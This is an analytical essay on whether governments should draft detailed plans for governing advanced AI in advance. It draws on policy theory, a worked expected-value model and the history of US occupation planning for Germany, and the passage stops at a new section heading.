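# Writing detailed governance plans for transformative technologies before they exist

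## The question, and how to judge an early plan

People who expect a technology to change the world sometimes write plans for governing it before it exists. An advance plan sets out in writing who should do what, and how, once a future technology or situation arrives. Armies and emergency services have long written such plans, and researchers now write them for artificial intelligence. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small team of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, which lays out year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task) until 2040. The group offers the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan is very specific. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay by a writer who contributed some of the plan's text, mentions more than a dozen supplements on implementation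 and an estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips.

One early reader praised the detail but complained that the plan rests on unstated political assumptions, including that American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's worldview by 2028. That complaint reflects a much older and more general one, that events make every plan of this kind obsolete. If that is true, the detail is wasted effort, or even harmful, because officials may feel bound by specifics that no longer fit. But if such plans can stay useful, a government that waits for the technology before it starts drafting will have nothing ready.

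### Plans and planning

Sceptics of detailed plans like to quote Dwight Eisenhower: "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." According to the Eisenhower Library, he said this in a speech to the National Defense Executive Reserve Conference on 14 November 1957. Eisenhower said he had heard the line long ago in the Army. *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020), a blog post by a former city and military planner, reprints a history of the saying by the website Quote Investigator. The website found an earlier version in a 1950 letter, in which Eisenhower credited "a very successful soldier" with the view that peacetime plans have no particular value but peacetime planning is indispensable. A British war correspondent had written in 1877 that plans are worthless once the fighting has begun. The now common wording, "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable", comes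 from Richard Nixon's *Six Crises* (1962), according to the quotation site WIST (2010).

*Quote of the day from Ike* (Chemjobber, 2015) reproduces the speech at some length. Eisenhower leads up to the line with a story about maps. Before the First World War, the Army's staff college at Leavenworth taught with maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Reformers thought it silly to train American officers on French terrain and replaced the maps with ones of Leavenworth and Gettysburg. About two years later, the Army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Eisenhower then said that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so the first thing to do is throw out the plans and start again, but people who have not been planning cannot start intelligently.

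The story is an odd proof of its moral. The maps that the reformers discarded were the right ones, as Joint Force Quarterly, a journal of the National Defense University, also points out, so the old course was correct on a specific detail. The story may show that officers who had practised on Gettysburg could still fight in Champagne, but Eisenhower asserted this without arguing for it. He was also talking about events that nobody expects, whereas people who write plans for advanced AI do expect it. They don't know when it will arrive or under what conditions, which is a smaller gap in knowledge, though still a large one.

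Despite these doubts, the distinction between a plan and planning still holds. Planning also trains people, gathers facts and forms contacts, all of which can outlast the document. Some exercises aim almost entirely at these benefits. In July 2026 the nonprofit Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust brought 46 people from AI laboratories, unions, civil society and international organisations to Washington to work through two very different futures and look for actions worth taking in either, as Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports. The exercise could not produce a single plan for one future, but it could help participants get to know one another and prepare for what might happen.

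The blogger who reprinted the Eisenhower history disagreed with it. Military staffs keep contingency plans for nearly everything, rehearse them with allies and revise them after each exercise, and in the blogger's experience an organisation without a written plan is improvising. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it is a useful corrective, because admirers of the saying tend to credit planning for every success and blame plans for every failure. The Diplomat's *The Key to Post-World War II US Strategic Thinking About Japan* comes close to doing this when it concedes that the reconstruction of Japan diverged from what Washington had planned before the surrender, but credits the good result to the expertise that the planning had built up. That may well be true, but to establish it a historian would have to trace how particular people used that expertise in particular decisions.

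### The Collingridge dilemma and the policy window

Waiting for better knowledge can make a technology harder to control, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge thought they seldom do. Early on, control is possible, but nobody knows enough about the social consequences to justify it. By the time the consequences are plain, control has become expensive and slow.

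Collingridge's example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 the car's design and use were easy to change, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later generations could see both, but by then society had been built around the car. Technologies become hard to change in this way because they come to depend on each other, so changing one requires changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on Collingridge's dilemma, points to a political cause as well: the constituencies that gather around a technology and want it to continue.

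An advance plan depends on good enough foresight. Collingridge thought this was hopeless for a new technology, so he recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily, a property he called corrigibility. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that later writers cite his dilemma of control far more than they engage with his remedies, which also include keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment.

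Croy points out a problem with the remedies. Corrigibility costs money, since someone must pay for monitoring and for correcting errors, and a planner who can predict nothing cannot tell how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy concludes that most technologies lie between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and can be predicted to some degree. That seems right, and it changes the question from whether to plan early to which particulars people can foresee well enough to write down. It also suggests treating the plan as Collingridge would treat the technology, because a plan that becomes law or gives an agency its purpose can become entrenched too. A sunset or review clause (a provision that ends a rule, or forces its reconsideration, at a set time) is one way to keep the plan easy to correct.

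Politics also limits when a plan can be adopted. A policy window is a short period, often after a shock, in which governments can adopt measures that were politically impossible before. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, takes an example from the researchers Zaidi and Dafoe. Between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the atomic bomb led people to seriously consider proposals to hand all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, an idea that would have sounded naive in ordinary times. The proposals failed, so a policy window doesn't guarantee that a plan will be adopted. Still, an official who starts drafting when the window opens may finish after it has shut. Astral Codex Ten defends *AI 2040* on this ground, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real change comes in crises and favours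 whoever has a plausible plan ready. But by Collingridge's argument, a plan prepared that early is written when people know least about the technology.

### How much detail

A plan is more detailed the more it specifies particulars, such as agencies, thresholds, dates and procedures, as well as aims. The table builds up an imaginary plan for AI systems that can design dangerous pathogens, starting with the loosest kind of provision and ending with the tightest. The last column gives an assumption each provision adds.

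| Level of detail | Example of a provision | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Nobody uses AI to make a biological weapon | The danger is real |
| Principle | Developers must show that a system is safe before they release it | Tests can tell a safe system from an unsafe one |
| Allocation of authority | The health ministry licenses each release | The ministry has the staff, the expertise and the legal power |
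| Operating procedure | The developer submits test results 60 days before release and the ministry replies within 30 | Releases are separate events, and few enough to review |
| Numerical trigger | These duties begin when training uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Computing power spent on training tracks dangerous capability |

A trigger is a condition fixed in advance, such as a capability, an amount of computing power or an event, at which a planned measure takes effect. Numerical triggers are the most exacting kind. In this plan, each row of the table depends on more assumptions than the row above it. If developers could reach the same capability with a tenth of the computing power, the trigger would fail, but the aim, the principle and perhaps the ministry's role would be unaffected.

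Comparing loose and detailed plans fairly is harder than it looks, because a plan that states only an aim assumes so little that it can hardly go out of date. Studies of old forecasts have the same problem. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can mark it right or wrong without first deciding what counts as reliable. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to mark. Because errors are easier to find in precise statements, a simple count of failed provisions will usually make the detailed plan look worse, even where it helped more.

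### Use, obsolescence and lock-in

Three tests apply to any advance plan once the event has come, and each calls for its own kind of record.

A plan was used if decision-makers drew on it. The best evidence is passages of the plan that reappear in orders or statutes, minutes in which officials discuss it, and requests for copies in the week of the crisis. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, since two competent groups with the same problem may reach the same answer independently. Citations can also mislead, because officials sometimes cite a plan to lend weight to a decision they have already made. If nobody consulted the plan but its drafters got the important jobs, the government used what they had learned from planning rather than the document itself, and staff lists and memoirs can show this.

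A plan is obsolete when its assumptions fail, either because the expected conditions never came about or because they had already passed. Showing this requires listing the plan's assumptions and comparing them with what happened. Amendments, waivers and clauses that nobody invoked are good places to start. Rejection is different from obsolescence, because officials may refuse a plan that fits the circumstances if they dislike its aims.

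Lock-in means that the plan still limited later choices, through law, institutions, habit or expectation, after the reasons for it had gone. The survival of an old provision proves little, because it may have survived because it works, and because some plans are meant to bind, such as treaties, which would be pointless if they left every party free. Convincing evidence would be that somebody wanted to do something else and could not, or could do it only with great difficulty or expense. Examples include failed attempts at repeal, legal advice that ruled out a sensible option, and a budget line for an agency whose task has ended.

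The tests work better on single provisions than on whole plans. A plan's division of authority may last for decades even if its timetable fails in the first month.

### What the occupations can teach, and what no case can

The Allied occupations of Germany and Japan after 1945 are a reasonable place to apply these tests. Officials could foresee that if they won, they would have to govern a defeated country, but not when, or what condition it would be in. They prepared for years, and a great deal depended on the result. American analysts began work on Japan before the war, according to The Diplomat. Someone planning for advanced AI is in much the same position as these officials.

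The differences are large, though. Armies had occupied defeated countries before, but nobody has ever governed a superintelligence. Germany and Japan were also existing societies with laws, ministries and railways that an analyst could study, even if Japan's were harder to study from Washington. And the governments that planned the occupations had armies in place to carry out their plans, whereas most people who write AI plans have no such power and must persuade companies and rival states. Because both differences made the occupation planner's job easier, plans that failed in Germany or Japan for lack of foresight are strong evidence of how hard the task is, while plans that succeeded there give only modest encouragement. The comparison may also mislead about lock-in, since a government can replace a directive (a binding order to those who carry out its policy, here mostly an occupation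 commander) much faster than a legislature can repeal a statute or states can renegotiate a treaty. Hatz's review makes a sensible general defence of such comparisons, which is that finding out that a policy would not transfer, and why, is also a lesson.

Whatever the comparison, more reading will not close the gaps in the evidence, because there are few cases and nobody can rerun 1945 without the plans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, faced these problems in 2013, when its director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked Jonah Sinick to develop the strongest version of an objection to its own work: even if AI is somewhat likely to arrive later this century, how can anyone know what to do about it so far in advance? Sinick's launch post, *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013), listed about a dozen cases in which people had predicted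 the future ten or more years out and acted on the prediction, or might have.

MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades* (2013) summarises the results, which were mixed. In the 1890s Svante Arrhenius worked out remarkably well how carbon dioxide warms the planet, but he badly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels and expected the warming to do good. If governments had acted on his forecast by burning more, they would have done harm even though his physics was nearly correct. Norbert Wiener's fear that automation would soon cause a slump worse than the Great Depression looked naive, and Sinick thought better habits of reasoning would have improved it even at the time. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study of population and resources with a reputation for failed prophecy, turned out to contain careful conditional claims that both its critics and its defenders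 had misrepresented.

The case closest to the plan/planning distinction came from India. The economist Lant Pritchett told the charity evaluator GiveWell that a think tank set up by the Ford Foundation seemed to achieve nothing for ten years, but that when the economic crisis of 1991 came, most of the key officials had absorbed its ideas. If true, this is a good example of preparation that was useful because of the people it influenced. Sinick could find no source or contact to verify it. MIRI published after only a few cases and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

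A reader of the launch post had already raised a more serious objection, that many of the cases on the list are famous because somebody turned out to be prescient or influential, so its ratio of successes to failures means almost nothing. Sinick replied that this was too strong and that he was not simply counting. The objection still applies to anyone who does count. Preparations for events that never came usually leave little trace, and Albania's bunkers, which another reader brought up, are an exception partly because concrete lasts. Open Philanthropy later noticed the same selection on both sides of the argument over long-range forecasting. Writers who think it feasible list a few old forecasts that look prescient, and writers who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly.

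## Arguments for and against detail in advance

People who disagree about advance plans often argue from general claims about crises, institutions and uncertainty, because the historical cases are few and poorly selected.

### Ideas ready for a crisis

Astral Codex Ten defends *AI 2040* with a claim that goes back to Milton Friedman's preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Friedman thought that only a crisis, actual or perceived, overcomes the enormous inertia of government arrangements, and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He saw it as his job to develop alternatives and keep them available until they became politically possible. One need not share his politics to agree. The Pluralistic blog post *Ideas Lying Around* (2023) calls Friedman a monster but says he was right about this.

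Friedman's own record suggests a more modest conclusion. His book listed fourteen government activities that he could not justify, including price supports, tariffs and the peacetime draft. Twenty years later, by his own count, only the draft had ended, and government policy had moved further from his position on many of the others. He thought experience, such as Vietnam, inflation and high taxes, had changed public opinion more than books had. An idea can evidently be available for decades without anybody adopting it. His list also consisted of things for the government to stop doing. Abolishing a tariff takes little design, whereas a system for inspecting AI chips takes a great deal, so his argument alone does not support writing detailed plans.

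Political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how issues gain attention in the US federal government, supports part of the case for detail in advance. Kingdon described three largely independent streams: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists work on, and political events such as elections and shifts in public mood. When a problem becomes pressing or the politics change, a policy window opens, and someone with a proposal has a short time to attach it to the problem before attention moves elsewhere. Specialists have usually argued over the surviving proposals for years, and Kingdon found that a proposal seldom survives unless they believe it could work in practice. An aim without a detailed plan would be unlikely to pass that test, because nobody can estimate its cost or look for its flaws.

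Kingdon also observes that advocates often attach a favourite solution to whatever problem comes along, which is a reason for caution. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, has a similar worry about AI. He expects human-level AI to displace white-collar workers, widen the gap between countries and overwhelm slow governments. Politicians would then consider drastic measures, some prudent and some disastrous. Even so, he advises against working out policy for superintelligence now. He argues that nobody knows enough about the systems, the risks or the governments that will face them, and that most specific proposals so far have proved inapplicable. He would rather prepare for the labour market effects, spread access to AI and help governments understand it, so that whoever decides later can decide calmly.

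This advice depends on how much time passes between human-level AI and superintelligence. Leicht assumes this gap is probably best measured in years, and he says his argument doesn't suit people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion. Several years would let officials draft policy for systems they had seen, but with only a few months they might have a healthier political environment and no policy ready to enact.

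### What takes years, and what can wait

Some preparations take a long time even when they are urgent. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that one cause may have been a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. People discover this sort of obstacle only when they plan down to the level of procedure, so a plan that just said "approve vaccines quickly" would have missed it.

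Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write powers that are both flexible and lawful. If governments start only when the risks are unmistakable, the best time for a proportionate response will probably have passed.

Verification tools, which one country uses to check that another is keeping an agreement, raise the same difficulty. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that all major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, but an agreement to ban them is very hard to verify and enforce. An agreement to limit AI training would have a similar problem until engineers had built tools to detect violations and rival governments had tested them enough to trust them. Nobody can say with confidence how long this would take. Engineers would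 also need more than a general aim before they could start, because a device that counts chips is different from one that recognises a training run. This is a better argument for detail than Friedman's because it shows why the particulars must come early.

One objection to planning in advance is that future AI will do the work better. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, will take over and make the plans irrelevant, while an aligned one can write better plans. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, if AI will soon speed up drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand today helps only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that shapes human preferences, because both will probably come late, but they would still like a few people to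 develop expertise.

The case for leaving detailed planning until more capable AI can help is weaker for problems that arrive before that help does, and for opportunities that close early. A group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country, and would then control any more capable AI that might follow. Political leaders also serve terms of several years, so whoever holds office when the technology arrives may have won it well beforehand.

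Agreement can be easier to reach before anyone knows who will benefit. If the United States and China each have some chance of reaching superintelligence first, both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, and so agree in advance that the winner will share. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to make such an agreement. The agreement is worthless unless it binds the winner, so the usual objection that early plans limit later choices doesn't apply here.

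MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue for starting early because precedents last. The Outer Space Treaty has stood effectively unchanged for almost 60 years, and they expect major new agreements on space by around 2027, so they see reason to influence the norms now. But lasting precedents could equally be a reason for caution, since a mistake in those norms might also last 60 years.

Even if AI advisers become excellent, governments may not use them in time. Procurement rules or worries about data privacy could keep them out of government offices, and politicians may ignore advice they dislike, as they already do with human experts. An adviser could also be sycophantic, or available only to a few powerful people. These risks are reasons to prepare governments for AI advice with detailed plans for procurement, security and access, but they give much less support to writing detailed policy on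 matters the advisers could work out from scratch.

### Multiplying assumptions

The simplest objection to detail is that each added assumption a plan depends on makes it less likely to work. Suppose a plan works only if ten independent assumptions all hold. If each is 90% likely, all ten will hold about 35% of the time. If each is 80% likely, they will all hold about 11% of the time. A reader may therefore find every assumption reasonable even though the plan will probably fail. Detail can hide this, since experiments have found that people often judge a more specific story to be more likely.

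The calculation depends on the ten assumptions being independent. A government that takes AI risk seriously is more likely both to fund inspectors and to negotiate with rivals, so those two assumptions tend to hold or fail together. If all ten always held or failed together, the plan would fit 80% of the time instead of 11%. Multiplying ten estimates without considering how they are connected can therefore make almost any plan look very unlikely to fit.

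However, if a shared assumption is wrong, every part of the plan that relies on it will be wrong too. A plan built on the International Energy Agency's solar forecasts, for example, would have had this problem throughout. Winter and Bullock mention that the agency underestimated the growth of solar power for over a decade, repeatedly expecting it to level off or fall while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year.

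### The value of waiting

When better information is on its way, a government that waits can adopt a measure only if the information supports it. Economists call the benefit of waiting option value. It disappears if the government could easily reverse its decision anyway, if nobody learns anything in the meantime, or if the information arrives too late to act on.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues for waiting in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*. He opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Ball suspected that AI models would soon create new biological and cyber risks, but he wasn't confident enough about the timing or nature of the threat to justify the cost of a new law. He said publicly that he would reconsider if models learned to reflect on their own reasoning and correct mistakes.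 After trying o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, he concluded that they had. A year later, he supported SB 53, the successor to SB 1047.

This is a good argument for waiting, but also for a little planning. Ball had stated a trigger before the event, which made it harder for him to keep finding reasons to delay. One of his readers pointed out that waiting also commits a government to inaction during a critical period. Ball expects the politics of AI to become coarser, so by the time lawmakers know which policy is wise, they may no longer be able to pass it.

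Option value is a reason to delay adopting a measure, but a much weaker reason to delay writing one, because an unadopted draft rules out very little. Friedman said the purpose of his books was to "keep options open", which is almost exactly what opponents of writing detailed plans in advance want to do by waiting.

Adopting a detailed plan is more dangerous than writing one because of path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make later alternatives harder to adopt. Winter and Bullock cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as a law that aged badly. It tried to regulate home taping, but the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. They contrast it with the hands-off approach to the early internet, which they think has aged much better. But the Act illustrates obsolescence more than path dependence, since they name no later policy that it prevented.

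Winter and Bullock's other, better example is a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation, for ten years in its original form. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to strip it from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Had the moratorium passed, it would have been hard to reverse or replace with federal rules. Opponents of early regulation can evidently also lock in their guesses about the future.

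### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes legal rules from standards by when their content is set. Lawmakers set a rule's content before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides afterwards what was reasonable.

A rule takes more work to write, because somebody must find out in advance what it should require. A standard takes more work to use, because the people it governs must work out what it requires, and a court must do so again when a case comes up. A rule is therefore more efficient when millions of people face the same situation, since lawmakers can investigate once and publish the answer. If the situation is rare or varies widely, a standard is better, because most of the advance research would be wasted.

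On this analysis, the arrival of superintelligence seems poorly suited to rules made in advance, because it happens once and has no precedent, but many of the decisions it involves may recur often. If inspectors must visit hundreds of data centres, the procedure for a visit is worth settling beforehand, even if nobody can yet say what a government should do when an inspector finds something alarming.

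The need for speed also favors working out details in advance. A court that hears a traffic case has months to decide what was reasonable, but officials in an emergency may have only hours, and working out the details then could be far harder than doing it early. Some details must also be settled early because people need to act on them. An AI company cannot build a secure facility overnight to meet a standard that officials define during the crisis, and two rival governments need to agree on what counts as cheating before either accuses the other.

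Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how complex that content is. A rule can be very simple, and a court can give a standard very complicated content. Drafters of a plan could likewise settle a simple matter in advance, such as which official may order a halt to training, and leave the complicated question of when to order it until they know more.

### A worked example

The arguments so far can go into one formula. The numbers below are illustrative, and no one has measured any of them.

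Net value = w[pV − (1 − p)qL] − c

Here w is the chance that a policy window opens, and p is the chance that the plan fits the circumstances when it does. V is the gain from using a fitting plan instead of improvising. If the plan doesn't fit, q is the chance that officials follow it anyway, and L is the resulting loss. The drafters use resources worth c to write the plan, whether or not a window ever opens.

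Suppose that w = 0.3, p = 0.2 (a one-in-five chance that the plan fits), V = 100, L = 40 and c = 2. If officials would follow a misfitting plan a quarter of the time (q = 0.25), the expected gain inside the brackets is 20 and the expected loss is 8. Multiplying the difference of 12 by 0.3 gives 3.6, and subtracting c leaves a net value of +1.6. If they would follow it three-quarters of the time (q = 0.75), the expected loss rises to 24 and the net value falls to −3.2. The plan breaks even when q is about 0.42.

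A plan that is unlikely to fit can still be worth writing if it is easy to drop. If it turns out not to fit, people can ignore it and lose only the work of writing it. The table shows the effect of changing only p.

| Chance that the plan fits (p) | Net value if easy to drop (q = 0.25) | Net value if hard to drop (q = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.7 | −7.1 |
| 0.2 | +1.6 | −3.2 |
| 0.3 | +4.9 | +0.7 |
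| 0.5 | +11.5 | +8.5 |

The plan that is easy to drop is worth writing if it has at least about a 15% chance of fitting, while the one that is harder to drop needs about 28%. Ease of dropping therefore matters most when a plan is unlikely to fit. A plan with at least a 50% chance of fitting is worth writing either way. Multiplying ten assumptions at 80% each gives about an 11% chance, which is too low even for the plan that is easy to drop.

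A higher chance of a window can make the result worse. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.75, the amount inside the brackets is negative, so the result falls to −6 if the window is certain to open. This is a problem for Friedman's argument, because if politicians in a crisis take whatever is lying around, they will sometimes take a plan that doesn't fit, and they will have little time to check. The haste that makes a ready plan valuable probably also raises q.

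Good AI advisers would mainly reduce V by making it easier to improvise. In the example with q = 0.25, the plan stops being worthwhile if V falls from 100 to below about 73. Detailed work on questions that AI could answer well and quickly is therefore a poor use of effort, even if the work is sound.

The formula also omits the benefits of planning itself. If the people who worked on the plan would be worth 11 to the government whenever a window opened, whether or not it used the document, even the plan with q = 0.75 would roughly break even.

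### Plans in separable parts

One failed assumption ruins a plan only if every part of the plan depends on it. Suppose drafters could divide the plan with ten independent assumptions, each 80% likely, into ten parts that each rely on one assumption. Each part would contribute a tenth of V if it fit and risk a tenth of L if it didn't. On average, eight parts would fit. With the other numbers unchanged, the net value would be +21.4 at q = 0.25 and +20.2 at q = 0.75, compared with about −1.5 and −6.8 for the same plan as a single block.

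The improvement is so large because the example generously assumes that eight parts out of ten deliver eight-tenths of the benefit. Often they would deliver less. A licensing office is of little use without a test for dangerous models, and a treaty on computing power may be worth nothing if the parties cannot verify compliance. Provisions like these depend on each other, even if a plan lists them separately.

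The parts may also share an unstated assumption. Suppose that all ten rely on the president taking the danger seriously, and that this is 50% likely. Each part then has a 40% chance of fitting, and the net value falls sharply but stays positive, at +8.2 when q = 0.25 and +4.6 when q = 0.75. The early reader who complained about political assumptions in *AI 2040* raised a problem of this kind, which even good supplements cannot fix.

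Drafters therefore have to design provisions to be separable. They can state the assumption behind each provision, give each agency a task that makes sense even if the other agencies are never created, and avoid making a useful provision depend on a doubtful one. Officials can then also drop part of a plan more easily, for example by rejecting the timetable but keeping the contact list.

### Radical Optionality

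Winter and Bullock take a position between regulating AI heavily now and leaving it to the market. They want governments to gather information and build the capacity to regulate, while leaving most of the substantive rules open. Their measures include reporting requirements for AI companies, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, better security at AI laboratories and much more hiring of experts. They think these measures would cost companies very little. For instance, they say a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months.

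The word "radical" refers to the amount of spending. Winter and Bullock believe governments should spend almost unlimited money and effort on keeping their options open. They think a small chance of improving such an important transition would justify this even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money.

They also want rules that can change. For example, they want an agency to be able to update the definition of a "frontier model" (one of the most capable AI models), because amending a statute takes too long. They also favour if-then commitments, rules that take effect only when a trigger occurs. These commitments are still small advance plans, and someone has to choose the trigger.

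Winter and Bullock's essay lists four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility of transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. The third is that it will have serious military uses and so need some government oversight, and the fourth is that governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight. A web version of the essay includes a fifth, that the benefits of transformative AI will likely outweigh its risks.

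The argument from multiplied assumptions applies here too. If the assumptions were independent and each 80% likely, all four would hold 41% of the time and all five 33%. But most of them are much more likely than that to be true, because they are so modest. An assumption that something is "a real possibility" is more likely to hold than one that gives a date, and there is little doubt that how to govern AI is uncertain. The fifth assumption is the easiest to dispute, and somebody who rejects it could still want governments to hire experts. In the formula's terms, Winter and Bullock have chosen measures with a high p and a low q. Those measures probably also have a lower V, since they leave the hardest decisions for later.

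Critics worry that governments will misuse the capacity. Winter and Bullock compare this to giving regulators a hammer and hoping they won't imagine nails. In a shorter article on the proposal, Bullock (2026) says he cannot promise that nobody will abuse the new powers. The essay relies on elected officials to oversee the agencies and deliberately leaves out broad emergency powers. As a warning, it says that US officials appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic, a domestic AI company, over a contract negotiation. Leaving out emergency powers is a sensible precaution, but it removes the powers a government would most want in a sudden crisis.

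Oversight may also be weaker than the essay assumes. A reader of Bullock's article cited a June 2026 Supreme Court decision that ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which has regulated much of the technology industry. The reader argued that if the president can remove an agency's leaders at will, the agency will struggle to build the expert staff that the strategy requires.

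The opposite risk is that nobody uses the capacity. An agency could have excellent staff and plenty of information about a dangerous model, but no agreement on which finding would justify action or what the action should be. Another reader of Bullock's article thought that the harder problem was deciding when to exercise the option. An official with no trigger and no prepared measure will always find it reasonable to wait for certainty. A government also needs some idea of what it may later want to do before it can decide whom to hire, because inspecting data centres requires different people and equipment from relying on lawsuits.

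Winter and Bullock could answer this objection by adding detailed drafts to their list. They object to premature detail because binding rules may burden innovation and be hard to change, but an unadopted draft does neither. The only expense is drafting time, which is small compared with the sums they are willing to spend. An agency could prepare several incompatible plans, state the assumptions behind each and discard those that stop making sense. The danger is that officials might treat one draft as settled policy, or rely on it in a crisis because no other was finished.

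## Case record: the plans for occupied Germany

The United States spent about three years preparing to govern Germany after its defeat. An Army school, a War Department staff, General Eisenhower's headquarters and an Allied commission in London worked on the preparations with little settled policy to guide them. They produced trained officers, a handbook for the officers, a directive for their commander and a map of occupation zones. These four products had very different outcomes after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

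### A school, a staff and a commission

The U.S. Army published a field manual on military government in July 1940, when an American occupation of Germany seemed extremely unlikely, according to Ziemke's official Army history, *The U.S. Army in the Occupation of Germany 1944-1946* (1975). The manual required corps and higher headquarters overseas to have a civil affairs section to deal with the civilian population. In February 1942 V Corps appointed a civil affairs officer, who based its plan on the manual and the Army's report on occupying the Rhineland after the First World War.

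That spring the Army opened a School of Military Government at the University of Virginia in Charlottesville. Its first commandant, according to ARSOF History's *BG Cornelius W. Wickersham*, was a reserve officer who had served on staffs in France in 1918. The first class met on 11 May 1942. The programme later spread to ten universities, and the school had graduated more than a thousand officers by February 1946. The War Department's memorandum *The School of Military Government* (November 1942) answers complaints that the faculty was second-rate and that theory took time from practical subjects. Roosevelt thought that governing civilians was a job for civilians, but the Army kept the task, largely because no civilian agency could put enough people into a war zone.

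In March 1943 the War Department created a Civil Affairs Division to coordinate policy and planning, and Major General John Hilldring soon took it over. His staff had to work without firm decisions about Germany because Roosevelt preferred to put them off. That left the War Department free to define the Army's job, and it did so narrowly, hoping the Army could keep order for a while and then hand over to somebody else.

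Allied planning went on separately in London. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in October 1943 to set up the European Advisory Commission, which began work in January 1944. It drafted the terms of surrender, the boundaries of the occupation zones and the control machinery through which the occupiers would govern together. The U.S. State Department dates the agreement on this machinery to 14 November 1944 and its amendment to 1 May 1945.

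### The handbook and the Morgenthau Plan

By June 1944 officers at Eisenhower's headquarters (SHAEF) were circulating drafts of the *Handbook for Military Government in Germany Prior to Defeat or Surrender*. The handbook opens with a warning that its contents may change and that military necessity and practicability override them in every instance. Its drafters knew they might be wrong about conditions, but they were less prepared for opposition from the president. HistoryNet quotes Senate historians who called the handbook "moderate and lenient throughout" because it aimed at a self-supporting Germany with a fairly high standard of living.

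Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury secretary, obtained a copy of the handbook and showed excerpts to Roosevelt. On 26 August 1944 Roosevelt told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that it was "pretty bad", and complained that it would restore Germany as though the country were Belgium or the Netherlands. SHAEF issued a harsher version in December.

Conditions in Germany had not yet proved the handbook wrong when President Roosevelt rejected it. Its drafters had guessed at a policy he had not made, and he disliked their guess. More detail would not have changed his mind, and Morgenthau might have had nothing to show him if the handbook had left out the passages on the economy.

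A committee of Stimson, Morgenthau and Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, then tried to agree on a policy. According to *Development of Postwar Policy in Germany*, Hull and Stimson both favoured a moderate approach, and their subordinates had written proposals that could have supported a constructive occupation, but distrust between the two departments got in the way. Morgenthau's more radical proposal was to dismantle the Ruhr's industry and divide the country. Under the Treasury programme, reprinted by Teaching American History, the military government would take no responsibility for prices, rationing, unemployment, housing or transport beyond what military operations required. In a letter to Roosevelt on 5 September, Stimson accepted most of a milder State Department paper as consistent with the War Department's own drafts, but objected to its last paragraph, which would have held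 the Germans to a subsistence standard of living.

Ten days later at Quebec, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a short memorandum in which they looked forward to a Germany "primarily agricultural and pastoral" in character. *Occupation and postwar treatment of Germany*, in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States* series, confirms the date as 15 September. Within about ten days newspapers had reported the plan and the quarrel in the cabinet. German propagandists used the story, and Roosevelt, who faced an election in November, backed away from the plan.

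On 20 October Roosevelt wrote to Hull, in a letter the U.S. State Department later published, that because the Allies had not yet occupied Germany he could not agree on what kind of Germany they wanted "in every detail". He also asked for a more specific ban on aircraft production, covering every component, so he was evidently willing to plan in detail on matters he had already decided.

### What JCS 1067 ordered

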